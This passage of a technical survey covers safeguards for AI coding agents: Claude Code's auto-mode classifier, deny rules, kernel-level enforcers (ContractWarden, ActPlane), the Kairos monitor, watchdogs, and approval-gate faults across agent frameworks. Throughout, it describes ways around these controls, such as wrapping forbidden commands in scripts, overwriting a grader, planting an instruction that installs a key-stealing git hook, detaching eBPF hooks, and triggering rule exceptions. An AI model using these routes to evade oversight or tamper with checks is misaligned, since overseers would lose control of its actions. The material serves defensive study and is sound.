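In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) as permission for a force-push. In others, it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version that did more good than harm.

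This finding is a reason to use `hard_deny` for actions that users rarely need. User consent does not override a `hard_deny` entry, so the classifier only has to recognise the action, and most of the examined errors were about consent. Such an entry may therefore be considerably more reliable than the overall miss rate suggests, though Anthropic has not published separate rates for the tiers.

The current requirement that users name the branch targets the same weakness. It narrows what counts as consent, but the classifier still has to judge whether the user's words meet it.

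### Later figures and outside tests

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026 and published new measurements. The largest study, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), compared auto mode with human approval. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. By subtraction, 110 got past both the testers and auto mode.

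The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. But the testers knew they were in a study and had no code of their own at stake, so developers at work may be more careful. The 89% also doesn't show an improvement on the March result, because the March test used overeager commands rather than clearly dangerous ones.

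Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged, using a language model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they did in each.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A second company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to mislead Claude models through planted instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. But the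 average success rate against the same models was only 0.09% even with no permission checks, so this test provides very little evidence about the classifier.

Anthropic commissioned both outside tests. In an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used harder, deliberately ambiguous requests and found that 81.0% of the actions auto mode should have blocked went ahead, some without reaching the classifier. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different kind of task and do not treat it as a contradiction.

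### Approval fatigue and the case for judgement

Before auto mode, the usual alternative to a fixed rule was to ask the user. Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. It takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they get so many. The decline in the testers' attention over a session is stronger evidence than the acceptance rate, which proves little alone because most requests are harmless and deserve approval.

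People also turn off the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules allowing some shell commands in advance. Many of those rules effectively allowed any code to run. A strict system can therefore protect less than a lenient one if it interrupts users so often that they switch it off. Fixed deny rules have an advantage here because they still apply in bypass mode.

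Fixed deny rules also block work that people want, such as a developer's deliberate force-push to a private branch. Anthropic's classifier can use what the user wrote to tell that force-push from a careless clean-up, at least some of the time.

Many limits that developers want cannot be written as fixed rules. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected CLAUDE.md files from 481 public projects and searched them for security instructions. A language model then checked each instruction against the controls built into Claude Code, and two security practitioners independently labelled a sample. Only about 4% to 16% of the instructions had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be.

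A deny rule can express "Never run npm publish", which forbids releasing a software package, but not "Never put customer secrets in logs", because somebody or something has to decide what counts as a secret. Both instructions are ordinary sentences in the same file, and Yan notes that developers get no indication of which kind they have written. Even the npm publish instruction has no fixed control behind it until the developer sets up the deny rule.

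The search looked for words such as "must" and "never" and found about two thirds of the instructions that a human reader identified, so the percentages describe only the instructions it found. They also count a match only where a control needs no extra code, so a team that writes its own checks could cover more.

People may also avoid fixed rules when they have the choice. In a second study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group reviewed each action individually, another left the decisions to a model, and a third wrote rules in advance for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting, with each rule set to "allow", "ask" or "never".

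The standing rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than individual approval did, and 14.5 points fewer than the model did, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then usually said yes. A standing rule blocks an action by itself only if its author chooses "never". Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133.

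In this study, individual approval did at least as well as the model, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's experiment. But this study's participants answered only 18 prompts, probably too few to cause much fatigue, and the prompts covered everyday actions such as purchases rather than shell commands. Neither study tested how well managed deny rules work when an administrator writes them and the user has no say.

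### Settings that weaken the rules

All these rules are in settings files, which Claude Code treats as protected. In auto mode, however, it usually protects them by sending attempted writes to the classifier, so by default the rules depend on the judgement of a model they are supposed to be independent of. In bypass mode, these writes go ahead unless a deny rule covers them. Anthropic offers a setting that makes the file-editing tools refuse writes to settings files in every mode, and a sandbox can make the operating system restrict shell commands as well.

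A developer cannot delete a `soft_deny` entry that the organisation has put in managed settings, but can override it by adding an `allow` entry. Anthropic cautions that the combination of organisation and developer entries is "not a hard policy boundary". An organisation that wants no exceptions has to use `hard_deny` or, if code can match the actions to be blocked, a managed `permissions.deny` rule.

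An administrator who tries to make the rules stricter can easily weaken them by mistake. Suppose the administrator writes a `hard_deny` list with a single entry against force-pushing. Unless the list also contains `"$defaults"`, it replaces the built-in list and discards the rule against data exfiltration. Claude Code then blocks force-pushes even when the user asks for them, but no longer unconditionally blocks sending secrets to an outside server. Similarly, a custom `soft_deny` list without `"$defaults"` discards every built-in soft block.

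The new list replaces the old rules, so the proof that adding a deny rule cannot permit anything new does not apply here. The operator can find the error by running `claude auto-mode config`, which prints the rules the classifier uses.

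## ContractWarden and ActPlane: deny rules inside the Linux kernel

A Claude Code deny rule for shell commands matches the text of a command, so an agent can get past it by putting the forbidden step in a script and running that. Other coding agents have the same gap. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), their built-in file tools can check the path of every file they touch, but the agents only compare shell commands with text patterns. An operating-system kernel can check each write to a file, whichever program attempts it. Two research systems from 2026, ContractWarden and ActPlane, enforce rules this way in the Linux kernel.

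### How Linux refuses an operation before it happens

A program cannot open a file or send data by itself. It makes a system call, a request to the operating-system kernel, which does the work and returns the result. Linux Security Modules (LSM) is a framework that lets extra security code check a request before the kernel carries it out. As Smalley, Fraser and Vance explain in *Linux Security Modules*, the framework places hooks at critical points in the kernel's code, and each hook calls functions that a security module supplies. If one of these functions returns an error when a program asks to open a file, the kernel does not open it and returns the error to the program.

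The framework also adds fields to the records that Linux keeps for processes, files and sockets (the endpoints of network connections), so that a module can attach its own labels to them. The framework doesn't block anything by itself. It dates from 2001, when the US National Security Agency presented its own access controls for Linux. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, responded by describing a general set of hooks that could support any security model. The framework became part of the main version of Linux in December 2003.

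Adding a security module used to require changing the operating-system kernel's source code or building a special add-on. eBPF is easier because it lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel. *eBPF Documentation* explains that a verifier first checks that each program always finishes, stays within its permitted memory and is not too large or complex. The verifier does not check what the program is for, so it will accept a deny rule that names the wrong file. Normally only privileged processes may load eBPF programs, so an ordinary agent cannot install its own.

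An eBPF program can attach to an LSM hook. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* gives the example of a hook that runs when a process asks for a new socket. The program returns 0 to allow the socket or an error to block it, usually EPERM ("operation not permitted").

Whoever writes a rule still has to get the details right. The sample program in the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* first checks whether an earlier program has refused the operation and, if so, passes the refusal on. This implements deny-overrides in two lines of code that a careless author could omit. The return codes are also easy to get wrong. For programs attached to a control group, a set of processes that Linux manages together, 0 refuses the operation and 1 allows it.

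Suppose an agent writes a script, "tidy.sh", with a line that overwrites its grader, and then runs "bash tidy.sh". A check on tool calls receives only those two words. When the script reaches that line, a process has to request write access to the grader from Linux, and the hook then runs with the grader as its target. This happens whether the request comes from the shell, a Python program or a compiled binary. Linux also creates every process, so a module can copy the agent's restrictions onto each child process as it starts.

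### ContractWarden: a contract before the task starts

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, describe a reference monitor for Linux built from eBPF programs on LSM hooks. A human keeps a list of assets, meaning files and directories that matter, and each task gets a contract that assigns one of three actions to every asset on the list:

- `allow` adds no restriction, although ordinary file permissions still apply.
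- `deny` refuses attempts to open, create, shorten, delete or rename the asset.
- `no_egress` lets the task use the asset locally, but cuts off network access for any process that reads it.

For a task on a billing service, the contract might allow the source code, deny the grader and put `no_egress` on the customer records. ContractWarden sets it up in six steps:

1. A language model proposes an action for each asset, working from identifiers and descriptions.
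2. A human makes the final choice for every asset.
3. A privileged program rejects the contract if it omits an asset, lists one twice or names one that is not on the list.
4. A launcher creates a process for the task but holds it before any of the task's code runs.
5. A privileged background service installs the rules, ties the contract to that process and reads the result back to check it.
6. The launcher lets the process run.

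If a check or the installation fails, the process stays blocked, so the set-up fails closed. Holding the process until the rules are installed also prevents a race in which the task could read a secret in its first few milliseconds.

The model's proposal may influence the human, but it cannot become policy unless the human approves it. Once the contract is in place, nothing the agent writes affects it. The human decides once per asset before the work begins, which should mean fewer prompts than approving each command. It is unknown whether people choose well in this arrangement, and Cui and colleagues leave alert fatigue and contract quality to future user studies.

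The three actions are rather coarse for a protected core. The `deny` action blocks both reading and writing, so no action fits a file that the agent should be able to read but not change, such as its own permission settings. The operator would need ordinary file permissions or another Linux mechanism for that. Cui and colleagues suggest using ContractWarden together with a container or with Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process give up some of its own access.

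### How restrictions join

The `no_egress` action has to follow the data, because a process that has read a secret can pass it to another process that has not. ContractWarden therefore gives every process and every supported object x a state with two parts:

S(x) = ⟨L(x), E(x)⟩.

L(x) is a row of 64 bits that records which tasks have influenced x. E(x) is a single bit, which is 1 if x carries the ban on network use. When information may have passed from one thing to another, the receiver's new state is the join of the two:

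⟨L₁, E₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨L₂, E₂⟩ = ⟨L₁ ∨ L₂, E₁ ∨ E₂⟩.

The join operator ∨ returns 1 if either bit is 1. ContractWarden joins a parent's state into that of a new process, a process's state into that of any file it gains write access to, and a file's state into that of any process that gains permission to read it.

Suppose that process A reads a customer file marked `no_egress` and saves a copy as "summary.txt". Process B, which has never touched the customer file, then opens the copy:

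| Event | E(A) | E(summary.txt) | E(B) | Can B use the network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both processes are running | 0 | No file yet | 0 | Yes |
| A reads the customer file | 1 | No file yet | 0 | Yes |
| A writes summary.txt | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B reads summary.txt | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

B's next attempt to send data fails with EPERM. This happens even if B connected before it read the copy, because ContractWarden checks each send as well as each new connection.

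The restriction never relaxes. Every update is a join, and 1 ∨ 0 and 1 ∨ 1 are both 1, so no sequence of reads, writes and new processes can turn E(B) back to 0. Loading a different program into the process doesn't clear the bit either. If the operator removes the rule on the customer file, it no longer affects later readers, but A and B remain restricted.

The bits in L(x) enforce `deny` in a similar way. Each denied file has its own row of bits showing which tasks are denied access to it, and ContractWarden refuses an operation if that row and L(x) both have a 1 in the same position. By the join rule, a process that reads a note from a restricted task takes on that task's bit, so the restricted task cannot use a note to get a less restricted process to open the file for it.

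The join extends the rule "never use the network after reading a secret file" to everything influenced by the process that read the file. The rule still ignores what a file contains, so B loses its network access even if summary.txt contains only the number of customers. A passes on the restriction when it gains write access to a file, even if it writes nothing. Cui and colleagues accept this overreach because tracking permissions is simpler than tracking bytes. They leave lifting the restriction to a trusted mechanism outside the task, which the prototype does not have.

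If an agent's model runs on a provider's servers, the agent's process would lose contact with the model after reading a `no_egress` file, because ContractWarden has no list of permitted destinations. Having a child process read the file instead doesn't help if the agent reads the answer through a pipe (a channel between two processes), since the restriction passes through pipes too. This problem didn't arise in the experiments because they used no live agents.

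### The 570 test runs

Cui and colleagues wrote 19 security tests and ran each of them 30 times in random order. All 570 runs passed. A pass depended on what Linux returned to the program and on what happened to the file or connection, not on what ContractWarden recorded about itself. The tests included:

- reaching a denied file through a second name or after renaming it,
- passing restricted data through a file, a pipe or a local socket,
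- sending over a connection opened before the process read the secret,
- starting a task with an invalid contract or a failed installation, in six variants.

Repeating the tests helps find timing errors, such as a task that occasionally starts before its rules are in place. It adds little evidence about attacks outside the 19 tests, which the developers derived from their own threat model. One of the passing tests also confirms a limit in how ContractWarden protects new files in a protected directory. ContractWarden searches up through a new file's parent directories, and the test checks that it finds a match at 31 levels but not at 32.

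In the paper's list of hooks, ordinary files acquire a restriction when a process opens them. A process could open its output file first, read the secret, and then write the secret to the file it already has open. If the restriction spreads only when a process opens a file, the copy would not acquire it. None of the 19 test descriptions includes this sequence.

### ActPlane: from project rules to operating-system policy

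ContractWarden enforces a short list of prohibitions. Three months earlier, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a more general system, *ActPlane*, for the rules that developers write in files such as CLAUDE.md. They collected such files from 64 popular projects and split them into 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 told the agent to do or avoid something. Linux can check 607 of those instructions (45%) by monitoring commands, files and connections. Most of the others concern the contents of files, such as coding style, or how the agent should reason and write.

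Many instructions are too vague to enforce as written. "Run the tests before committing" doesn't name the test command, and "never modify upstream code" doesn't say where that code is. Of the instructions with some effect that software could check, 73.6% depended on knowledge of the project or the current task. ActPlane therefore lets an agent translate them, since it has already read the project. For a project in the Go language, the translated rule reads roughly as follows:

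kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0 since write "**/*.go"

This rule allows a commit only if the tests have run successfully since the last change to a Go file. A compiler turns the rule into a compact table, which eBPF programs in the kernel check at each relevant event. ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and network endpoints and passes them on, much as ContractWarden does.

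A rule has one of three effects. `notify` sends the agent a message and lets the action proceed. `block` refuses the system call before it takes effect, and the agent can then try something else. `kill` ends the process, but only after the operation that triggered the rule. In the example, that operation is starting Git, so the process normally ends before it has committed anything. If the rule forbids writing to a file, though, `kill` ends the process after the write. A hard deny rule that protects a grader or a log from changes should therefore use `block`, although `kill` does more to stop a hostile program from trying another way.

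Agents may also add rules while they work, which seems to conflict with the idea of a protected policy. ActPlane handles this by giving each group of processes a policy domain D:

policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D).

A domain inherits every rule of its parent and may add its own, but it cannot remove or weaken an inherited one. A checker in the kernel enforces this and also rejects any new rule that would create a label satisfying the "unless" part of an inherited rule. Without that check, an agent could leave a prohibition in place but trigger its exception, as can happen with FORGE's helper rules.

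Zheng and colleagues claim a safety guarantee only for rules that a privileged process loads before the agent starts. Rules the agent writes for itself can help a cooperative agent avoid mistakes, but a compromised agent could write useless ones.

### Explaining a refusal to the agent

An agent that receives only an EPERM error can't tell whether it has broken a rule or mistyped a path. Each ActPlane rule therefore includes a reason, such as an instruction to run the tests before committing. When the rule fires, ActPlane writes the reason to a file, and the software around the agent passes it to the model. Nothing the model writes in reply affects the verdict.

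To test this, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real projects and had an agent generate five short work sessions for each. Two of the five obeyed the rule and three broke it. One of the three violations was a direct tool call, one was inside a script, and one was in a file that looked harmless. The team replayed all 190 sessions and let the agent continue for up to five more steps. A language model then judged whether the agent had returned to the rule after a violation, or had finished properly if there was none:

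| System | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant sessions disturbed (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that filters tool calls | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| Data-flow tracking between tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane with explanations | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

The checks on tool calls did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations, but caught almost none of the violations in harmless-looking files.

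The version of ActPlane without explanations detected 75.4% of the violations and the version with them detected 77.2%, so explanations made hardly any difference to detection. The large difference in the table comes from what the agent did afterwards. That later behaviour is the right measure for a rule meant to help an agent work properly. Detection rates are more relevant to a hard deny rule, which only has to stop the action, provided that the rule blocks the action and does not merely notify.

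Most of the remaining errors came from the translation. Rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 disturbances, and rules that were too narrow missed violations. The team showed the translating agent the 28 uncorrected violations and let it revise its rules once. When the team reran those sessions, 26 ended correctly. Because the agent had just studied the same sessions, this result shows that the rules can be repaired, but not how well the repaired rules would work on new cases.

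A further experiment used 361 workplace tasks from a benchmark in which fulfilling the request requires an unsafe action, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. Before each task, a model read the request and wrote rules for it. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the agent had behaved safely without it. The requests often described the danger openly, which made it easier to write a matching rule in advance. The rule writer would not have this advantage if the danger came from an instruction hidden in a document that the agent reads later.

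### What enforcement at this level costs

The eBPF programs run at every relevant system call, so they slow down any work that makes many of them. Cui and colleagues compared ContractWarden with a fixed version of ActPlane on three workloads that open and read files over and over. The figures are the median extra running time:

| Machine | Workload | ContractWarden | ActPlane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual | Public files | 12.0% | 33.4% |
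| Virtual | Protected files | 12.9% | 61.0% |
| Virtual | 14 assets | 12.3% | 52.4% |
| Physical | Public files | 58.3% | 136.9% |
| Physical | Protected files | 61.5% | 170.7% |
| Physical | 14 assets | 35.8% | 179.0% |

The percentages are higher on the physical machine because it does the underlying work much faster. On public files, ContractWarden added 1.75 seconds to a run of 14.9 seconds in the virtual machine and 0.47 seconds to a run of 0.81 seconds on the physical one. In a separate test with a million rounds of opening, reading and closing a file, it added about a quarter of a microsecond per round.

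*ActPlane* reports much lower figures for its own system. With 32 rules loaded, replaying an agent's recorded actions took 1.9% longer and compiling Linux took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. The two sets of results are compatible. On the ActPlane team's machine, opening a file normally took 0.58 microseconds, but 6.92 with 32 rules, so a program that mostly opens files will slow down severely. An agent spends most of its time waiting for its model, which takes 2 to 10 seconds per turn. If it opened 10,000 files in one turn, ActPlane with 32 rules would add about 0.06 seconds. The delay would hardly be noticeable for most agents, but neither paper measured a live agent's total running time with and without the rules.

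Cui and colleagues also ran their 19 security tests on ActPlane. It passed nine, partly passed four, failed three and did not support two. In the remaining test, it worked too differently to compare. Some of the shortfalls matter for a hard deny rule. ActPlane did not check data as it was being sent, so a process could read a secret and send it over a connection that was already open. In another test, it blocked the creation of a file but left an empty one behind.

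These results favour ContractWarden partly because its developers chose the tests to match their own design. ActPlane ran each test once, while ContractWarden ran each 30 times, and the tests do not cover rules about the order of events, such as requiring a software test run before a commit. Cui and colleagues acknowledge all of this and say the comparison is not a general ranking. Operators who use ActPlane to protect secrets would still need to add the missing check on sending.

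### The objection that purpose is invisible at this level

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* makes the most serious argument against relying on the operating-system kernel. It separates actions that are always forbidden, such as deleting a production database, from actions whose acceptability depends on context. Deleting database records looks dangerous even when the user has asked the agent to "clean up my test data". Reading customer records and then immediately sending an email may be a data breach, even if each action is permitted on its own.

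A hook receives the name of an operation, a file or an address, and the process that asked, but not the user's request. It usually cannot read what a program sends over the network, because the program has already encrypted it. Deleting test records and deleting customer records may both appear as writes to the same database file. AARM therefore rates this level as the hardest of its four designs to bypass but the one with the least context, and forbids vendors to claim compliance based on it alone. *AgentKernel* similarly notes that an instruction planted in a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls, and that when an agent hands a task to a more privileged agent, the exchange appears to Linux only as messages between processes.

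The objection is weak against hard deny rules because they ignore purpose. A ban on writing to the grader depends only on the target, the operation and the identity of the process, all of which are available to a hook.

The objection also leaves out the operating-system kernel's ability to record what a process has done before. AARM holds that enforcement at this level cannot decide whether a combination of actions breaks a policy. But ContractWarden's `no_egress` and ActPlane's rule about tests and commits both do this, using labels on processes and files. They work because the policy can be expressed in terms of files, commands and connections. They still cannot decide whether a particular recipient should get the customer records.

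Someone with more context can also make the decision in advance. In ContractWarden, a human considers the task and its assets before work starts. In ActPlane, an agent turns the project's instructions into exact commands and paths. The kernel then enforces a flat rule that reflects that context. This doesn't help when the need for an exception becomes clear only partway through the task.

For such cases, *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) proposes delaying the decision. The agent runs inside a small virtual machine, and a monitor around it can permit, refuse or hold each effect that would leave that machine. Suppose a web page tells the agent to install a script that Git will run before every commit. Such scripts are common in honest projects, but they are also a good way to plant an attack. The monitor keeps the script in a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent continue.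 When the agent commits, the script tries to send the user's private key to an outside server, and a fixed rule blocks it. A language model or a human then reviews the held script in light of that attempt and discards it. The monitor is thus a working example of an edit automaton.

On AgentDojo, this approach reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks. When the monitor instead refused every action it could not approve under its policy, attacks succeeded about as often, but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. This drop comes from refusing every doubtful case, so it does not measure how many harmless tasks would fail under a short list of hard deny rules, which would affect far fewer actions.

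The reviewing model can be fooled, because it reads material an attacker may have written. Hempel and colleagues limit the damage by letting it decide only the cases the fixed policy leaves open, so it cannot release anything the policy refuses. The method cannot hold a request whose answer the agent needs immediately, such as fetching a web page, so the monitor has to decide on such requests before they go out.

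AARM has a similar arrangement, in which a checker that can see the conversation makes most decisions and rules in the operating-system kernel act as a backstop. If an action needs approval from both, a denial from either one blocks it (deny-overrides). The checker can use the user's request to stop an unwanted email, and the kernel blocks a write to the grader even if the checker is persuaded to approve it.

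### What stays outside

ContractWarden protects only the assets on its list. The contract checker makes sure that every listed asset has an action, but it cannot detect an asset that nobody listed, such as the settings file that selects the grader. It also cannot detect when the human has chosen `allow` by mistake.

ContractWarden also follows restrictions only through ordinary files, pipes and local sockets, not through every way in which processes can communicate or every type of device. The 28 unsafe tasks that ActPlane failed to stop included changes to a database inside a separate service, where the agent only sends a request and the service's own process does the writing. Others involved harmful text in a chat message or a file, which rules about system calls do not address. An agent can also get around a rule that names a program. For example, if it writes its own substitute for Git,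 a rule about starting "git" will not match. Rules about the files themselves still apply to the substitute, so they are the better choice for a protected core.

ContractWarden's 64 bits also limit how many tasks it can distinguish, and the prototype has no safe way to reuse a bit. When a task ends, a file may still carry its bit, and a new task given the same bit would inherit unrelated restrictions.

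Both systems stop working if the agent gains control of the operating-system kernel, which could happen through a flaw in Linux or because somebody ran the agent as root (the Linux administrator account). A process with sufficient privileges can detach an eBPF program from its hook, and the deny rule then no longer applies. ContractWarden assumes that the task lacks these privileges. A task running as root has them, so an operator should check the task's privileges before relying on ContractWarden.

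The monitor in *Kairos* can withstand a more serious compromise than ContractWarden and ActPlane can, because it runs outside the agent's virtual machine and treats everything inside as untrusted. An agent that took over the virtual machine's kernel would still have to send every file change and network request through the monitor. The monitor adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation, compared with microseconds or less for ContractWarden and ActPlane. The design also moves trust from the virtual machine's kernel to the host machine and the software that isolates the virtual machine from it. Hempel and colleagues do not consider an agent that escapes from the virtual machine.

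## The Stop Means Stop gate: watchdogs and time limits

If someone detaches an eBPF program from its hook, Linux keeps running without the deny rule and raises no alarm. A deny rule takes effect only when a working enforcer evaluates an action, so it cannot show that the enforcer has stopped working, that a human decision never arrived, or that an action took a path the gate does not cover.

In the logging example, the kernel might crash overnight. The operator might go on holiday while the agent's request to switch off the logger waits for an answer. Or the agent might stop the logger with a shell command that never reaches the kernel. The crash and the unanswered request are liveness failures, which a monitor can detect only with a deadline, and a watchdog sets that deadline.

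### Timers, heartbeats and start-up dependencies

One kind of watchdog is a timer that stops the agent unless a signal resets it before it runs out. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) uses this design on supercomputers, where one job runs on many machines, called nodes. Each node regularly sends a group of coordinators short messages about its condition, called heartbeats. If a heartbeat reports no problem, the coordinators grant the node a lease, which lets it keep working for a limited time. If the heartbeat reports a problem, they move to evict the node.

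The node works out on its own clock when its lease ends:

expiry = time it sent the heartbeat + length of the lease − safety margin.

Suppose the lease lasts ten seconds, the margin is one second, and the node sends a heartbeat at noon. If no new lease arrives, the node stops working nine seconds after noon. The coordinators count the full ten seconds from when they received the heartbeat, slightly after noon, so they treat the lease as valid for at least another second. The node therefore always stops before the coordinators treat its lease as expired. A cut network cable has the same effect as a crash, because no new lease arrives.

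In a heartbeat monitor, the receiver runs the timer. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting what agents are doing, requires the server to mark an agent as unreachable after 2.5 heartbeat intervals without a message, which allows for one lost heartbeat and some network delay. Agents may not report themselves as unreachable, because a failed agent cannot be relied on to report its failure. Messages from other components about an agent do not count as its heartbeats.

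*HearthNet* (2026), which coordinates agents in a smart home, waits for two missed intervals, with a default of 60 seconds. When a crashed agent restarts and sends a command under an expired lease, the system rejects the command and makes the agent request a new authorisation. Both monitors watch agents, but an operator can monitor a trusted kernel the same way. The kernel sends the heartbeats, and the watchdog halts the agent when they stop.

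Dobrin and Chmiel require a start-up dependency, so that the agent cannot run without its kernel. Their agent also stops consequential actions if the kernel later stays unreachable for longer than the circuit breaker tolerates. They use the programs that start and restart services on the host to make the agent's lifecycle depend on the kernel's, so killing the kernel also disables the agent. The operator should keep this dependency in the host's settings, because an agent that can edit its own code could delete a check written in that code.

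Agents that start other agents complicate all three designs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent in charge of others pass on any order to shut down. An agent that crashes may not pass the order on, so the framework also recommends a time limit on every agent, so that orphaned agents shut down by themselves.

### How many actions pass before the halt

Suppose the kernel sends a heartbeat every 5 seconds, the watchdog halts the agent after three misses, and halting takes one second. In the worst case, the kernel fails just after it sends a heartbeat. The third miss comes 15 seconds later, and the agent stops after 16 seconds. At two actions a second, the agent can perform up to 32 actions in that time.

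Let h be the interval between heartbeats, m the number of misses, s the time it takes to stop the agent, and r its rate of action. The largest number of actions in that time is

N = r × (m × h + s) = 2 × (3 × 5 + 1) = 32.

If the gate fails open, all 32 can pass without a check. If it fails closed, none can pass, because each needs authorisation from the kernel, which is down. An action that the kernel authorised before it died may still finish. In the fail-closed case, the watchdog mainly alerts the operator or restarts the kernel.

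Thirty-two actions may not seem like many, but a single one could delete the deny rules. The operator can reduce the number by halting sooner, at the price of more false halts, in which the watchdog stops a healthy system because heartbeats went missing on the way. At one heartbeat every 5 seconds, the kernel sends 17,280 a day. If the network loses 1% of them at random, the trade-off looks like this:

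| Misses before a halt | Actions that can pass if the gate fails open | False halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | About 173 a day |
| 2 | 22 | About 1.7 a day |
| 3 | 32 | About one every two months |

Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the last two rows are probably too optimistic. A gate that fails closed makes the choice easier, because the operator can wait for more misses without letting any unchecked action through.

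False halts can cause harm as well as waste time. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system of rules and monitors for robots that halts all actions if the monitoring layer crashes. The paper acknowledges that halting may itself cause failures in time-critical work. A coding agent can usually stop between two commands without harm, but a robot that stops while lowering a heavy load may be more dangerous than one that finishes the movement. For such tasks, the operator has to define a safe way to stop as well as a time limit.

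### What six agent frameworks stop

A live kernel can still fail to enforce a human's decision if an action runs before the decision arrives. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested this on six widely used agent frameworks, the software libraries with which developers build agents. The frameworks offer controls that pause a run for approval, cancel it or end it after a time limit. An operator would reasonably expect four things of them:

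- No action that needs approval runs before the decision.
- A rejected action never runs.
- A resumed run does not repeat an action it has already carried out.
- Nothing further takes effect after the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout.

None of the six frameworks met all four expectations. Khan tested them with small programs that contained no language model, so the results depend only on the framework. The most serious fault, which Khan calls a sibling leak, occurs when an agent proposes two actions in the same step. Suppose one is a refund that needs approval and the other is a message telling the customer the money is on its way. The framework pauses the refund but sends the message. If the operator then rejects the refund, the customer has already received a message promising it.

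The table shows where an action took effect when it should not have:

| Framework | During an approval pause | Again after resuming | After cancellation | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
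| CrewAI | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes | Caller waits, action still lands |

CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval gate for an action to bypass. The cancellation failures in the five Python frameworks involve tools that run on a separate thread, which the framework cannot interrupt. The OpenAI kit avoids the timeout problem by rejecting time limits on tools it cannot stop. These differences suggest that better design can prevent at least some of these faults.

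Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, each with one approval gate. All 577 actions that shared a step with the gate ran during the pause, and none of the 694 scheduled for later did. Actions in the gate's step finish before the framework returns control to anyone who could reject them, so a faster operator would not help.

Khan tested whether language models trigger the fault by giving four models three tasks, 100 times each, and running their proposals through LangGraph. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's model for none. The leak occurred whenever a model put the two actions in one step, so the differences between models reflect how often each combines actions.

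Khan chose those three tasks because they tend to produce the fault, so the 18% rate does not describe ordinary use. On customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, models proposed 71 sets of actions that included a consequential one, and none of these sets also included a harmless lookup. But GPT-4o combined two or more consequential actions in 9 of its 52 sets, and in all 500 runs of tasks that call for two, such as deploying software and announcing it. Operators who rely on a model to take one action at a time may find that the next model behaves differently.

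### A gate that holds actions until someone decides

Khan argues that if actions in one step can run at the same time and an approval gate pauses only its own branch, one of three things happens. The framework makes every action in the step wait, which loses the speed of running them together; some action takes effect while approval is still pending; or a component outside the step's schedule decides when each action may take effect.

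Khan built such a component, SoundGate, as a separate process. A short piece of code around each tool submits the action to the gate and carries it out only if the gate releases it. Each submission includes the name of the run, a key that identifies the action, and a flag that marks whether it needs approval. The gate then works through five steps and stops at the first that applies:

1. If the operator has cancelled the run, it refuses.
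2. If it has already released this action, it refuses a duplicate.
3. If somebody has rejected this action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The gate is content-blind, and it can permit, refuse or hold an action. A hold is suitable when a human may want to allow the action, and a hard deny rule when nobody should approve it during normal work.

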